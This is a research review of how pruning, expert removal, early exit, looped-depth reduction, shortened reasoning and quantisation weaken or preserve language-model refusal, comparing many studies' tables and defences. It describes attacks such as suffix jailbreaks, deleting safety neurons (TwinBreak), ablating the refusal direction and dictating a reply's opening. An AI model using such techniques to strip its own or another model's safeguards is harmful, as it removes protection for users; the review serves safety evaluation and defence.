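With ordinary calibration data, both models still refused nearly as many plain requests as before pruning, but they resisted the suffix attack less well. Harmful calibration data preserved most of that resistance, as the worked example suggests. But the calibration and test requests came from the same collection, which probably makes the result look better than it is. With 100 requests, a gap of three or four points could also be due to chance.

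Magnitude pruning did the most damage to refusal in Llama-2, but it may have damaged the model's other abilities too. Chhabra and Khalili left out the magnitude-pruned Llama-3 model because it had lost so much general performance. They also counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, so a model that produced nonsense would look dangerous.

### Light and heavy pruning

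*Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (Patel, Gervacio and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 finding by Boyi Wei and other researchers that removing as little as 3% of a model's weights can compromise its safety. An attacker can look for these weights, whereas an engineer pruning for efficiency removes them only by accident or because the score used to select weights happens to rank them low.

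Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, pruned six small chat models by magnitude and gave each of them 100 plain harmful prompts. They concluded that pruning severely destabilises safety training, and their main measure counts the prompts that a model refused before pruning but not afterwards. They also report how many prompts changed outcome in either direction. Subtracting one from the other gives the number that the model refused only after pruning. With 20% of the weights removed, the counts are:

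| Model | Stopped refusing | Started refusing | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 14 | 10 | −4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 10 | 12 | +2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7 | 2 | −5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 7 | +3 |
| Mistral-7B | 7 | 5 | −2 |

The models lost 44 refusals and gained 40. With 10% removed, they lost 28 and gained 35, and none of the six models refused fewer prompts overall. Light pruning therefore changed which requests the models refused much more than how many. That is still a problem if the newly answered requests are the dangerous ones. The counts are rough because Li and colleagues treated any reply containing a word such as "illegal" or "harmful" as a refusal, even if it answered the request and only added a warning.

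Light pruning can make a model harder to jailbreak. In *Pruning for Protection*, Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) put 225 malicious tasks into each of ten jailbreak prompts and tested three chat models before and after pruning their attention layers with Wanda. LLaMA-2 Chat improved most, with refusal rates rising by an average of 8.5% across five kinds of task. Mistral, which refused least before pruning, barely improved. The researchers say that pruning 10% to 30% helps, but in this test the benefit to LLaMA-2 peaked at 20%, and at 30% the model refused less than before pruning.

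They suggest that pruning made the model attend more to the malicious task and less to the cover story around it. That would help against jailbreaks without strengthening refusal itself. Their evidence from an automated attack is weak. The attack succeeded on 4 of 10 requests against the unpruned model, on none after 30% pruning, and on 4 again after 40% pruning.

Hasan et al. and Chhabra and Khalili both applied Wanda to the same Llama-2 chat model but reached opposite conclusions about attacks. Most of the disagreement probably comes from how much they removed. Attention layers hold about a third of the model's weights, so when Hasan et al. pruned 20% of those layers, they removed only about 6% of the model, whereas Chhabra and Khalili removed half. The benefit Hasan et al. measured had disappeared by the time they had removed about 10% of the model. The attacks also differed, so this explanation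 is plausible but untested.

In the LLaMA-2 model that Hasan pruned, maths ability declined before refusal did. With 20% of the attention weights removed, refusals had risen, while the score on the maths test GSM8K had fallen from 19.7% to 18.2%. When refusals fell below their original level, at 30%, the maths score was down to 15.5%, a loss of more than a fifth. General knowledge declined less, with the MMLU score falling from 48.3% to 47.0%.

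At higher levels of pruning, a loss of refusal is difficult to tell from a loss of coherence. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a sharp change in a vision-language model when pruning with Wanda removed between 30% and 50% of its weights. At 50%, the model complied with fewer harmful requests, mainly because more of its replies made no sense.

### Refusal deleted or only harder to trigger

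Pruned models seem to keep their internal mechanism for refusal. In every compressed model that Chhabra and Khalili examined, a single direction of internal activity still controlled refusal. Removing that direction made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Deleting half the weights apparently made refusal harder to trigger under attack without eliminating it.

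The two researchers link the loss of safety to a shift in where this direction arises. The best layer or token position changed in most of the pruned models but not in the quantised ones. Their results for Llama-3 count against the link. The version calibrated on Alpaca kept its original layer and position but was less safe than the version calibrated on harmful requests, whose layer or position shifted.

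The components that refusal needs are also harder to find than the 3% figure implies. In *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, deleting 30 components identified as critical to safety, on top of 50% pruning, left a genuine refusal rate of 32.5%, compared with 32.6% after deleting random components.

### Keeping the weights that refusal needs

Patel and colleagues try to protect refusal while the model runs. Their system decides afresh what to prune for each batch of prompts:

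1. Build a small probe from a few of the tokens and run it several layers ahead.
2. Compare its pattern of activity with stored patterns from harmful and harmless prompts.
3. If it is closer to the harmful pattern by a set margin, reserve space for the channels (inputs to a layer) that are most active on harmful prompts, up to 30% of all channels.
4. Fill the remaining space with the highest-scoring channels, and prune the rest.

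With 30% of its channels pruned, one model had a refusal rate of 57% with the safeguard and 38% without it. The paper attributes two different sets of gains to Llama-2, so at least one is mislabelled. In its more useful table of errors, which treats the unpruned model's decisions as correct, the safeguard cut the rate of wrongly accepted prompts by about a fifth for Llama-2 (from 31.3% to 25.4%) and by almost half for Qwen2.5-14B (from 16.9% to 9.2%).

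Broadening the calibration data is a remedy that takes fewer resources. In *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026) removed 60% of the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with SparseGPT, a method that adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the deleted ones. They used 128 passages of calibration text in each run and varied only the kind of text. The table shows the percentage of its original score that the model kept.

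| Calibration text | General | Common sense | Code | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 60.7 | 84.4 | 0.4 | 14.5 |
| Maths problems | 46.2 | 81.8 | 19.9 | 52.2 |
| Equal mix of four kinds | 59.7 | 85.3 | 52.3 | 37.8 |

When Xu and colleagues calibrated on web pages, the model lost almost all its ability to write code. With the mixture, it kept half of it and scored one point lower on general ability. This is the clearest demonstration that pruning can remove an ability that the calibration data barely cover. Xu and colleagues did not test refusal, so the result is not direct evidence about it, but ordinary web text contains few refusals of harmful requests.

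The choice of calibration text mattered much less under Wanda, where the mixture raised code retention only from 1.3% to 14.7%. Chhabra and Khalili used Wanda, so harmful calibration prompts might preserve refusal better under SparseGPT than their results indicate. Averaged over the four abilities, the benefit of a mixture over web text also grew with the amount of pruning, from 4.6 points at 30% to 18.8 points at 60%.

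### Pruning aimed at unsafe behaviour

Engineers can also use pruning to remove harmful behaviour. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) collected safe and unsafe replies from a model and calculated a Wanda score for each weight on each set, counting only the reply's tokens. They divided the unsafe score by the safe one. The weight's size appears in both scores and cancels out, so the ratio mainly measures how much more active the weight's input is during unsafe replies. They removed weights with high ratios in stages, recalculating as they went, until about 3% of the model was gone.

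| Model | Unsafe replies | Over-refusal | Usefulness (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 22.8% → 1.2% | 22.7% → 46.0% | 8.07 → 7.13 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 24.2% → 4.3% | 17.7% → 25.3% | 8.78 → 7.67 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.8% → 3.8% | 16.3% → 24.3% | 8.90 → 8.06 |

All three models became much safer and noticeably less useful. Mistral-7B refused almost half of the harmless test prompts. Removing the 3% in a single pass, spread evenly, was far worse and left Mistral-7B with 11.2% unsafe replies and a usefulness score of 2.70. The method also doesn't make the model faster, since the time per reply stayed at about 70 milliseconds.

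The effect of pruning on refusal may depend on whether the model has already been trained to refuse. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that removing the weights behind harmful output raised refusal rates in models with alignment training but lowered them in models without it. When the harmful reply is suppressed, a model with alignment training can give the refusal it learned instead.

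### Removing whole experts

Engineers can delete entire experts from a mixture-of-experts model. This saves memory but not computation, because the router still sends each token to the same number of experts. *Benchmarking Composable Compression Techniques in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) finds that deleting experts reduces quality far more than quantisation does.

The obvious way to prune a mixture-of-experts model is to delete the experts that the router selects least often on calibration text. This could weaken refusal if harmful requests depend on experts that ordinary text seldom uses. Sun and colleagues found that harmful requests rely on a narrow subset of experts, but ordinary text could also use those experts often.

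Other scores don't penalise an expert for being rarely used, because they average its contribution over only the tokens routed to it. Suppose expert 1 handles 20% of tokens and contributes an output of average size 1, while expert 2 handles 0.1% and contributes an output of average size 3. Ranking by frequency would remove expert 2 first, whereas ranking by average contribution would remove expert 1 first. In *REAP the Experts*, Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2026) used an average-contribution score to remove half the experts from two large models with almost no loss in code generation.

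Song and Zheng (2026), in *RAZOR*, argue that the effect of deleting an expert depends on how well the remaining experts can replace it. If three equally weighted experts output 8, 3 and 10, the layer's output is their average, 7. Deleting the expert with the smallest output raises the average by 2, to 9, while deleting the one that outputs 8 lowers it by only 0.5, to 6.5. Their score estimates this change for each expert, taking into account the substitute that the router would select. The table gives average scores on nine tests of reasoning, coding and other abilities.

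| Model and share of experts removed | Unpruned | By frequency | REAP | RAZOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash, 25% | 44.8 | 40.4 | 42.4 | 44.5 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, 50% | 44.8 | 27.9 | 34.5 | 40.1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 25% | 61.6 | 58.4 | 59.8 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 50% | 61.6 | 50.0 | 55.7 | 58.7 |

Removing experts by frequency did the most harm in every case, but it did not consistently remove trained behaviour before other abilities. When GLM lost half its experts this way, its score on competition maths fell from 31.7% to zero, while its score for following explicit instructions fell only from 79.7% to 62.8%. Qwen instead lost more in instruction following (15% of its original score) than in maths (10%).

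None of the nine tests measures refusal. Song and Zheng kept safety text out of their calibration data and checked how closely the pruned models' predictions on such text matched those of the original models. They warn that this check doesn't establish safety, and that removing experts can change safety-related responses even when task scores stay stable. *It Takes a MAESTRO To Prune Bad Experts* (2026) goes a little further and reports broadly stable scores on tests of gender bias, truthfulness and moral judgement, which most earlier work on pruning had omitted.

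The most relevant study of permanent expert removal is *Unmasking the Hidden Fairness, Bias, and Safety Costs of Compression*, by Szentmiklossy, Lasby and colleagues (2026). They compressed two mixture-of-experts models while varying the proportion of safety data, and found that methods that remove or merge experts were highly sensitive to that proportion. One merging method was the least stable, and quantisation was generally steadier. Some heavily pruned models looked less erratic on selected fairness tests, although their answers to matched prompts had drifted further from the original model's. These findings support the idea that the choice of data determines much of the damage, but they concern fairness and safety behaviour in general and don't establish that pruning removes refusal before other abilities.

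Deleting experts can improve safety if the developer first decides what they contain. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes moving hazardous knowledge into particular experts and then removing them. In Qwen3.5, this cut the score on hazardous biology questions from 83.2% to 32.4%, but it also lowered the MMLU score from 82.4% to 77.2%. RMU, an existing unlearning method, cut the hazardous biology score only to 44.1% but did not lower the MMLU score.

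### Neurons that disappear during training

The nearest thing to pruning-aware training in these experiments is a defence against attackers. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, wanted to make refusal depend on more neurons, so that nobody could remove it by deleting a few. Their method has five steps:

1. Give the model pairs of closely matched harmful and harmless prompts, and find the neurons whose activity differs most between them.
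2. Switch off the most important of these neurons.
3. Train the rest of the model to prefer safe replies over unsafe ones.
4. Switch off the next most important neurons and continue training, until all of those found in step 1 are off.
5. Switch them all back on.

The table shows how harmful the models' replies were under two attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1. TwinBreak deletes the neurons that matter most for safety, and the other attack removes the refusal direction. The last column gives the average success rate of ten kinds of jailbreak prompt.

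| Model | TwinBreak | Refusal direction removed | Jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.80 → 0.08 | 41.6% → 13.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.75 → 0.05 | 48.3% → 17.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.57 → 0.30 | 53.1% → 33.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.70 → 0.09 | 68.8% → 27.2% |

TwinBreak searched for safety neurons again in each trained model, so the defence did more than protect the original safety neurons. Over-refusal stayed between 1% and 4%, but the training data included prompts from the test set used to measure it.

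These results are good evidence that refusal can move to other neurons when its usual ones disappear, but weak evidence about efficiency training, because step 5 leaves the model the same size. The attacks also target neurons for their role in safety, which ordinary pruning scores do not. Hooker and colleagues did prune networks permanently during training, but those networks classified photographs.

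The training data also favoured the recovery of refusal. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko used 1,000 preference pairs about safety and 1,000 harmless examples, so training continued to reinforce safe replies as the neurons were switched off. When a developer prunes during training on ordinary text, the remaining weights are not trained to take over refusal in this way. Repeating the procedure without the safety pairs, and leaving the neurons off, would show how much of the recovery came from the data.

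## Early exit, fewer active experts and shorter reasoning

A developer can reduce the computation a model does per answer without pruning it, by stopping at an intermediate layer, running fewer experts per token or shortening its reasoning. These shortcuts may weaken refusal if refusal depends on the computation they skip. Some only require changing a setting, while others require a training objective that prepares the model for them.

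### The early-exit loss

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and an output head turns the last layer's result into probabilities for the next token. The head has learned to read only the last layer, so stopping sooner usually produces poor text. In *LayerSkip*, Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained models to give usable outputs at many depths, using the loss

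L = Σ wₗ·Lₗ

Here Lₗ is the error in predicting the next token when the head is applied to layer l, and the weights wₗ sum to 1. Later layers get larger weights because prediction is easier there. In a four-layer model, one of the paper's settings would give weights of 0, 0.045, 0.136 and 0.818.

The early-exit loss can reduce the full model's accuracy. Training every exit at every step made the last layer less accurate, so the researchers trained only some exits at a time. The full Llama 3 8B model's MMLU score still fell from 66.5% to 60.5%, and its score on primary-school maths fell from 54.2% to 45.0%. The early-exit loss may not explain all of the decline, because the researchers compared the model with the original and not with a copy trained further on the same text.

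LayerSkip also uses layer dropout, which skips layers at random during training so that the model relies less on the later ones. The chance of skipping rises from zero at the first layer to a maximum at the last. With 32 layers and a maximum of 10%, training skips the 17th layer for 4.3% of examples. If refusals depend on a late layer and the training text contains no refusals, the model learns to process ordinary text without that layer, but the loss does not reward it for producing refusals in earlier layers.

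### Stopping before the refusal

LayerSkip exits at a fixed layer. Other methods, such as CALM (2022), decide token by token, stopping once the model is confident enough in its prediction. A simple version stops at the first layer where the most probable token reaches a set threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and a harmful request produces these probabilities for the first word of the reply:

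| Layer | "Sure" | "Sorry" |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 16 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| 24 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 32 | 0.04 | 0.94 |

An early-exit system could stop at layer 16 and write "Sure" when the full model would have refused. Real models do change their predictions between layers. When Elhoushi and colleagues gave Llama 7B a coding prompt, it predicted the word "range" as early as layer 7, switched to something else between layers 22 and 26, and then returned to "range".

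Tuning the threshold on ordinary traffic may not prevent such errors, because few of those prompts call for refusal. An early-exit loss helps only if the training data include refusals. On a refusal example, the loss at layer 16 would be −log 0.03, or about 3.5, and training would push that layer towards predicting "Sorry".

### Drafts that the full model checks

An early exit is much safer if it produces only a draft. In LayerSkip's version of speculative decoding, the early layers write several tokens and the remaining layers check them together. The system keeps the draft up to the first disagreement, where it substitutes the full model's token. In the example above, "Sorry" would replace "Sure". This method made generation 1.34 to 2.16 times as fast. But the check preserves the output of the model as trained, so it can't undo any damage the early-exit loss has done to the full model.

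In *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, Kadadekar (2026) tested whether an unsafe draft could affect the checked output. The final text was the same on all 4,006 samples whether the drafting model was an ordinary one or one trained to prefer harmful replies. The tests used separate drafting models, not early exits, and the models always chose the most probable token.

Some systems gain speed by relaxing the check, so that they accept drafted tokens the full model would not have chosen. *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this raised the risk of jailbreaks much faster than it reduced usefulness, mainly because of the first few drafted tokens. Kadadekar found no loss of safety with one relaxed check, but the main tests could not reliably detect changes smaller than about 7 to 8 percentage points for each pair of models.

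### Where recognition and refusal take shape

Models seem to distinguish harmful requests from normal ones well before they form a refusal. In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers on the internal state at each layer. Within the first few layers, the classifiers separated malicious from normal prompts with over 95% accuracy, even in models without safety training. They also converted the intermediate states into words. In a safety-trained Llama 2 model with 32 layers, words with a positive or negative tone appeared around layers 16 to 24, and the later layers turned them into the opening of an answer or a refusal. Models without safety training did not form these words.

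The accuracy figure may be too high. The malicious prompts came from public test sets, while GPT-4 and Claude wrote the normal ones, so the classifiers could have relied partly on differences in style.

Studies disagree about which layers matter for refusal. According to *HARC* (2026), the internal directions for harmfulness and refusal in Llama-3.1-8B are most alike near layer 12 and differ most in layers 20 to 28. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) describes copying weights from a safety-trained model into the model it was built from. Copying only part of layer 8 restored roughly half or more of the refusals gained by copying a whole block of middle layers. A similar experiment on another pair of models produced almost no refusals.

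Detecting harmful prompts in the early layers could make early exit a defence. In *EEG-Defender*, Zhao, Dou and Huang (2024) compared the model's internal state for each prompt, in the early and middle layers, with its average states for harmful and harmless prompts. Their system refuses a prompt if the state is closer to the harmful average in enough of those layers. It reduced the success of jailbreaks by about 85%. Jailbreaks were easier to distinguish from harmless prompts in the early layers than in the late ones.

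That system has an explicit rule for refusing, whereas an ordinary early exit just takes the next word from an intermediate layer. If the layers that turn recognition of harm into refusal have not run, the model may comply with a request that its internal state represents as harmful.

### Tests on models that skip layers

Few studies appear to have tested the safety of such models directly. *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) examines FlexiDepth and DiffSkip, two methods for choosing which layers, or parts of layers, each token skips. The table compares them with the full Llama-3-8B-Instruct model and with the paper's own method, also called SafeDepth. The first two columns show unsafe replies to two sets of jailbreaks.

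| Model | WildJailbreak | HarmBench jailbreaks | Over-refusal | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | 8.3% | 9.0% | 4.4% | 67.0% | 70.4% |
| FlexiDepth | 41.7% | 55.4% | 12.0% | 65.5% | 65.7% |
| DiffSkip | 31.3% | 45.6% | 12.0% | 63.4% | 63.3% |
| SafeDepth | 30.2% | 25.3% | 4.0% | 58.8% | 66.6% |

FlexiDepth, which skips layers to save computation, gave unsafe replies to five times as many WildJailbreak prompts as the full model, while its MMLU score fell by only 1.4 points. It was safer on StrongREJECT, a set of plain harmful requests, where unsafe replies rose only from 0.3% to 1.6%. On WildJailbreak, FlexiDepth used 78% more computation per reply than the full model because it wrote longer answers.

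To find out when skipping layers mattered, Li and Harris made FlexiDepth run all its layers at different stages. Running them only while the model read the prompt cut unsafe replies on WildJailbreak to 9.6%, but raised over-refusal to 27.6%. Running them only while it wrote the reply left unsafe replies at 36.4%. With all layers running throughout, unsafe replies were 7.6% and over-refusal was 7.2%, close to the original model's rates. This is good evidence that skipping layers caused most of the damage, chiefly while the model read the prompt.

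Some layers mattered much more than others. Restoring layer 18 or layer 20 alone during reading cut unsafe replies from 50.0% to 21.9%, while restoring layer 32 changed nothing. The percentages appear to come from only 32 prompts, so smaller differences between layers mean little.

SafeDepth comes close to testing the effect of an efficiency objective on safety. Its first stage trains a router to choose which layers to run. The loss is the usual prediction error plus a penalty on the number of layers run. After this stage, 46.8% of replies to WildJailbreak were unsafe, although the GSM8K score was still 67.8%. A second stage trains the router to prefer choices that lead to safe and useful replies. This lowered the unsafe share to 30.2%, still more than three times the full model's. Li and Harris did not report a run without the penalty, so the penalty's contribution is unknown.

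### Models that repeat their layers

A recurrent-depth model applies the same block of layers several times, and an operator can reduce the number of loops without changing any weights. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) measured how this affects refusal. The table shows results for two Ouro models trained with four loops. The safety figures exclude garbled replies.

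| Model and loops | Helped with harmful requests | Refused harmless requests | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion weights, 4 loops | 3.8% | 4.6% | 77.5% |
| 2 loops | 20.5% | 6.2% | 69.2% |
| 1 loop | 62.2% | 17.3% | 30.8% |
| 2.6 billion weights, 4 loops | 3.5% | 5.0% | 80.0% |
| 2 loops | 5.4% | 6.1% | 78.3% |
| 1 loop | 34.4% | 13.3% | 51.7% |

Halving the loops made the smaller model five times as likely to help with a harmful request but hardly affected the larger one. Both models still contained the information needed to recognise harmful prompts, and a simple classifier could separate these from harmless ones almost as well after one loop as after four. The models' built-in rule for stopping early did not use this information. It ran nearly the same number of loops for both kinds of prompt, with an average difference of at most 0.058 of a loop.

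The evidence that refusal disappears before other abilities is weaker. At one loop, refusal had fallen further than maths ability in all three looped models tested, but the difference was statistically clear in only one. Ordinary models showed the opposite pattern. With two of its 28 layers deleted, Qwen3-1.7B kept 89% of the gap between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests, but only 63% of its maths ability.

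This seems to contradict the FlexiDepth results, but two differences between the experiments could explain it. FlexiDepth adds trained components meant to preserve the quality of ordinary text, whereas Azizi and colleagues simply deleted layers. Li and Harris also found most of the damage on jailbreaks, while the deletion test used direct requests.

Azizi and colleagues reduced refusals of harmless requests by changing the safety training. They gave another Ouro model, also with 1.4 billion weights, the same refusal training in two forms. One applied the loss only after the last loop, and the other applied it after a randomly chosen loop for each example. At two loops, both versions helped with about 1% of harmful requests, but the last-loop version refused 44.9% of harmless ones and the random-loop version refused 27.5%. The model without refusal training refused 15.1%. Random-loop training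 left maths accuracy at full depth unchanged at 78.3%.

Random-depth training is similar to applying an early-exit loss to data that include refusals. The result therefore suggests that an early-exit loss need not weaken refusal, provided that the model learns from its training data when to refuse at intermediate depths. The remedy is incomplete because the model refuses more than a quarter of harmless requests, which few users would accept.

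### Running fewer experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, an operator can run every layer but send each token through fewer experts than the model used in training. *SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026), by a team that overlaps with Azizi's, tested this on nine models. Using about two thirds of the usual number of experts per token made text generation 15% to 28% faster when a server handled eight requests at once, because it had to read fewer weights from memory. With 128 requests, the gain was at most 5% on four of the six models timed, since a large batch uses nearly every expert anyway.

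The researchers gave each model 472 harmful requests, both on their own and inside jailbreaks. The table shows attack success rates for a jailbreak that forbids apologies and disclaimers, on the three models where the rate rose significantly.

| Model | All chosen experts | Two thirds | Two thirds, with SafeStart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 46.6% | 65.0% | 46.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 43.6% | 50.2% | 44.2% |
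| OLMoE | 24.2% | 33.7% | 25.5% |

MMLU scores fell by less than two points, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the change. Human judges confirmed most of the rise for Qwen1.5-MoE, which was 13.6 percentage points when they counted only clearly harmful replies. They found a much smaller rise for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which could have been due to chance. The effect also depended on the model and the prompt. Two models became safer against the same jailbreak, and Qwen1.5-MoE showed no net change on plain requests.

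A general decline in capability doesn't explain the result for Qwen1.5-MoE. A 4-bit version of the model lost more accuracy than the version with fewer experts, yet the 4-bit version's attack success rate fell by 8.5 points.

The missing experts may not be the main cause either. If the router gives a token's four chosen experts weights of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, dropping the last one lowers the total from 0.8 to 0.7, and the experts together contribute less to the layer's output. Some models rescale the weights to keep the total constant. All five models that don't rescale became easier to jailbreak at some level of reduction. Of the four that rescale, only Qwen3-30B became easier to jailbreak, and only when cut from eight experts to two, by which point its accuracy had collapsed. Lowering the total weight while keeping every expert raised attack success on all three models in the table. Removing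 experts while restoring the total raised attack success only on Qwen1.5-MoE. On the other two, refusal seems to have depended more on the full strength of the experts' output than on the particular experts removed.

Most of the rise in harmful replies came from using fewer experts at the start. Of the 101 Qwen1.5-MoE replies that became harmful, 92 differed from the original model's reply at the first token. Using fewer experts for only the prompt and first token, then continuing with the full model, reproduced 91% of the rise for Qwen1.5-MoE and 62% for OLMoE. This fits the account that refusal is concentrated in the opening tokens, and the FlexiDepth result that skipping layers does the most harm while the model reads the prompt.

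SafeStart spends the full amount of computation where it matters most:

1. Run all the usual experts while the model reads the prompt.
2. Keep running them for the first eight tokens of the reply.
3. Run the smaller number for every later token.

Keeping the full set of experts for only one token worked nearly as well on the original prompts, but keeping it for longer worked better on new ones. On 889 requests not used in the design, running fewer experts raised attack success by 21.4 points for Qwen1.5-MoE, 5.8 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 10.3 for OLMoE. With SafeStart, the rises were 0.6, 2.6 and 0.8 points. SafeStart kept at least 85% of the gain in generation speed for batches of 8 or 32 requests, and 60% to 65% in a test with Qwen1.5-MoE where requests arrived at random times.

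The protection is weaker if a jailbreak delays the model's decision or dictates the first words of the reply. Dictating the opening raised attack success on Ling-lite by 12.5 points with SafeStart and by 6.8 points without it. The researchers did not test attackers who knew about the method, and their implementation covers only single-turn conversations.

### Length penalties and shorter reasoning

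Developers can train reasoning models to write out less of their working. A simple reward for reinforcement learning is

R = r − a·n

where r is the score for the answer, n is the number of reasoning tokens and a is the coefficient of the length penalty. Suppose a is 0.0001, and the model spends 150 tokens on each task checking whether the request is dangerous. The check costs 0.015. If skipping it would reduce the score on every dangerous request from 1 to 0, the check pays for itself only when more than 1.5% of the training tasks are dangerous. A length penalty could also encourage refusal, because a refusal needs little reasoning, but only if the score gives credit for refusing.

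*Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares models that reason more briefly with the models they came from. Its widest comparison used Qwen3-8B and included two versions of L1, which uses reinforcement learning to control the length of reasoning, and TokenSkip, which removes tokens from the reasoning. It also included the researchers' own method, preference training on pairs in which the better reply is also the shorter one. The table shows the share of replies to 400 harmful requests that a classifier judged safe, and the average length of reasoning on those requests.

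| Version of Qwen3-8B | Safe replies | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.8% | 682 |
| L1-Exact | 58.8% | 553 |
| L1-Max | 58.0% | 505 |
| Instruction to "be concise" | 63.0% | 880 |
| TokenSkip | 65.3% | 500 |
| Preference training | 65.0% | 648 |

L1 clearly made the model less safe, while the drops of three or four points for TokenSkip and preference training could be due to chance. Reasoning length alone explains little of the change in safety, since TokenSkip produced the shortest reasoning but the smallest drop. The instruction to be concise made reasoning longer on these requests. L1 also raised the model's completion of harmful tasks with software tools from 55.5% to about 61.5%, but improved its scores on multilingual questions.

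The effect of shorter reasoning on safety varied between models. L1 lowered the share of safe replies by less than two percentage points in a distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen, but that model had given safe replies to only 30.5% of requests before. In QwQ-32B-Preview, another method halved the reasoning length and lowered the share of safe replies from 64.2% to 54.2%. The largest reductions in length were in a distilled version of Qwen3-8B, where preference training shortened the average from 1,378 tokens to 376 and raised the share of safe replies from 71.5% to 82.2%. Merging that model's weights with another model's also shortened its reasoning, and the share of safe replies ranged from 62.0% to 75.2% depending on the merging formula.

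Zeng and colleagues suggest two ways that shortening a model's reasoning could cause harm. Further training might overwrite what the model learned about safety, or the model might lose the part of its reasoning in which it considers possible harm. Losing that part should matter less for models that decide immediately whether a request is harmful, such as the distilled Llama whose refusals depended heavily on the first sentence of its reasoning.

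The study can't separate these explanations, because L1 changed both the model's weights and the length of its reasoning. A control copy trained on the same tasks without the length penalty would show how much of the harm comes from further training. Researchers could then cut off the control's reasoning at the penalised model's average length to see how much refusal depends on the length of reasoning.

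## Whether ordinary tests detect the loss of safety behaviour

Developers usually check a model that has been made more efficient with accuracy tests and perplexity. These scores often don't fall when the model refuses less, so a conflict between efficiency and safety can be hard to notice. However, some of the evidence that the scores stay steady is weaker than it looks.

### How scores stay steady while refusal falls

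Tests such as MMLU contain no harmful requests, so their scores fall along with refusal only if the same damage also reaches ordinary abilities.

Perplexity can stay almost the same when a model stops refusing, even when measured on text that contains refusals. Suppose a model opens its reply to a harmful request with "Sorry" with probability 0.55 and "Sure" with probability 0.45, and compression swaps the two probabilities. If the model always writes the most probable token, it now complies. On a 200-token refusal that starts with "Sorry", the loss on the first token rises from 0.60 to 0.80, but the average loss rises by only 0.001, and perplexity by 0.1%.

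Overall accuracy also hides changes in individual answers that cancel out. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, called answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right after compression "flips". Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The share of answers that flipped was typically about five times the change in accuracy. Accuracy was identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the compressed model got different questions right. These comparisons tested accuracy, not safety, but lost and gained refusals can also offset each other, as in the lightly pruned models that lost 44 refusals and gained 40.

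### Quantised models with good scores and fewer refusals

Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, is the most common way to fit a model onto a small computer. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested whether safety tests are unnecessary for a quantised model that still writes well. Kadadekar compressed six models with up to about 7 billion weights to a range of precisions in GGUF, a popular file format, and to 4 bits with two other methods, AWQ and GPTQ. This gave 51 versions, including the baselines.

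Each version answered 735 prompts that measured quality and 468 that measured safety. One quality score was BERTScore, which compares the meaning of a reply with that of a reference answer. Kadadekar labelled a version a "hidden danger" if quality fell by no more than 2 percentage points while refusal fell by at least 10. Nine of the 45 compressed versions qualified:

| Model | Method | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
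|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GGUF, 3-bit | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GGUF, 2-bit | +2.4 | −12.3 |

A developer who checked only quality would probably have approved all nine. The number of bits doesn't explain the pattern, since seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions were hidden dangers but none of the six 4-bit GGUF versions was.

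The software may explain part of this difference. Kadadekar ran the GGUF versions through one program and the AWQ and GPTQ versions through others. An 8-point rise in quality is also an odd result for compression. If the programs formatted prompts differently, the formatting could have caused some of the lost refusals, because the special tokens that mark who is speaking can strongly affect refusal.

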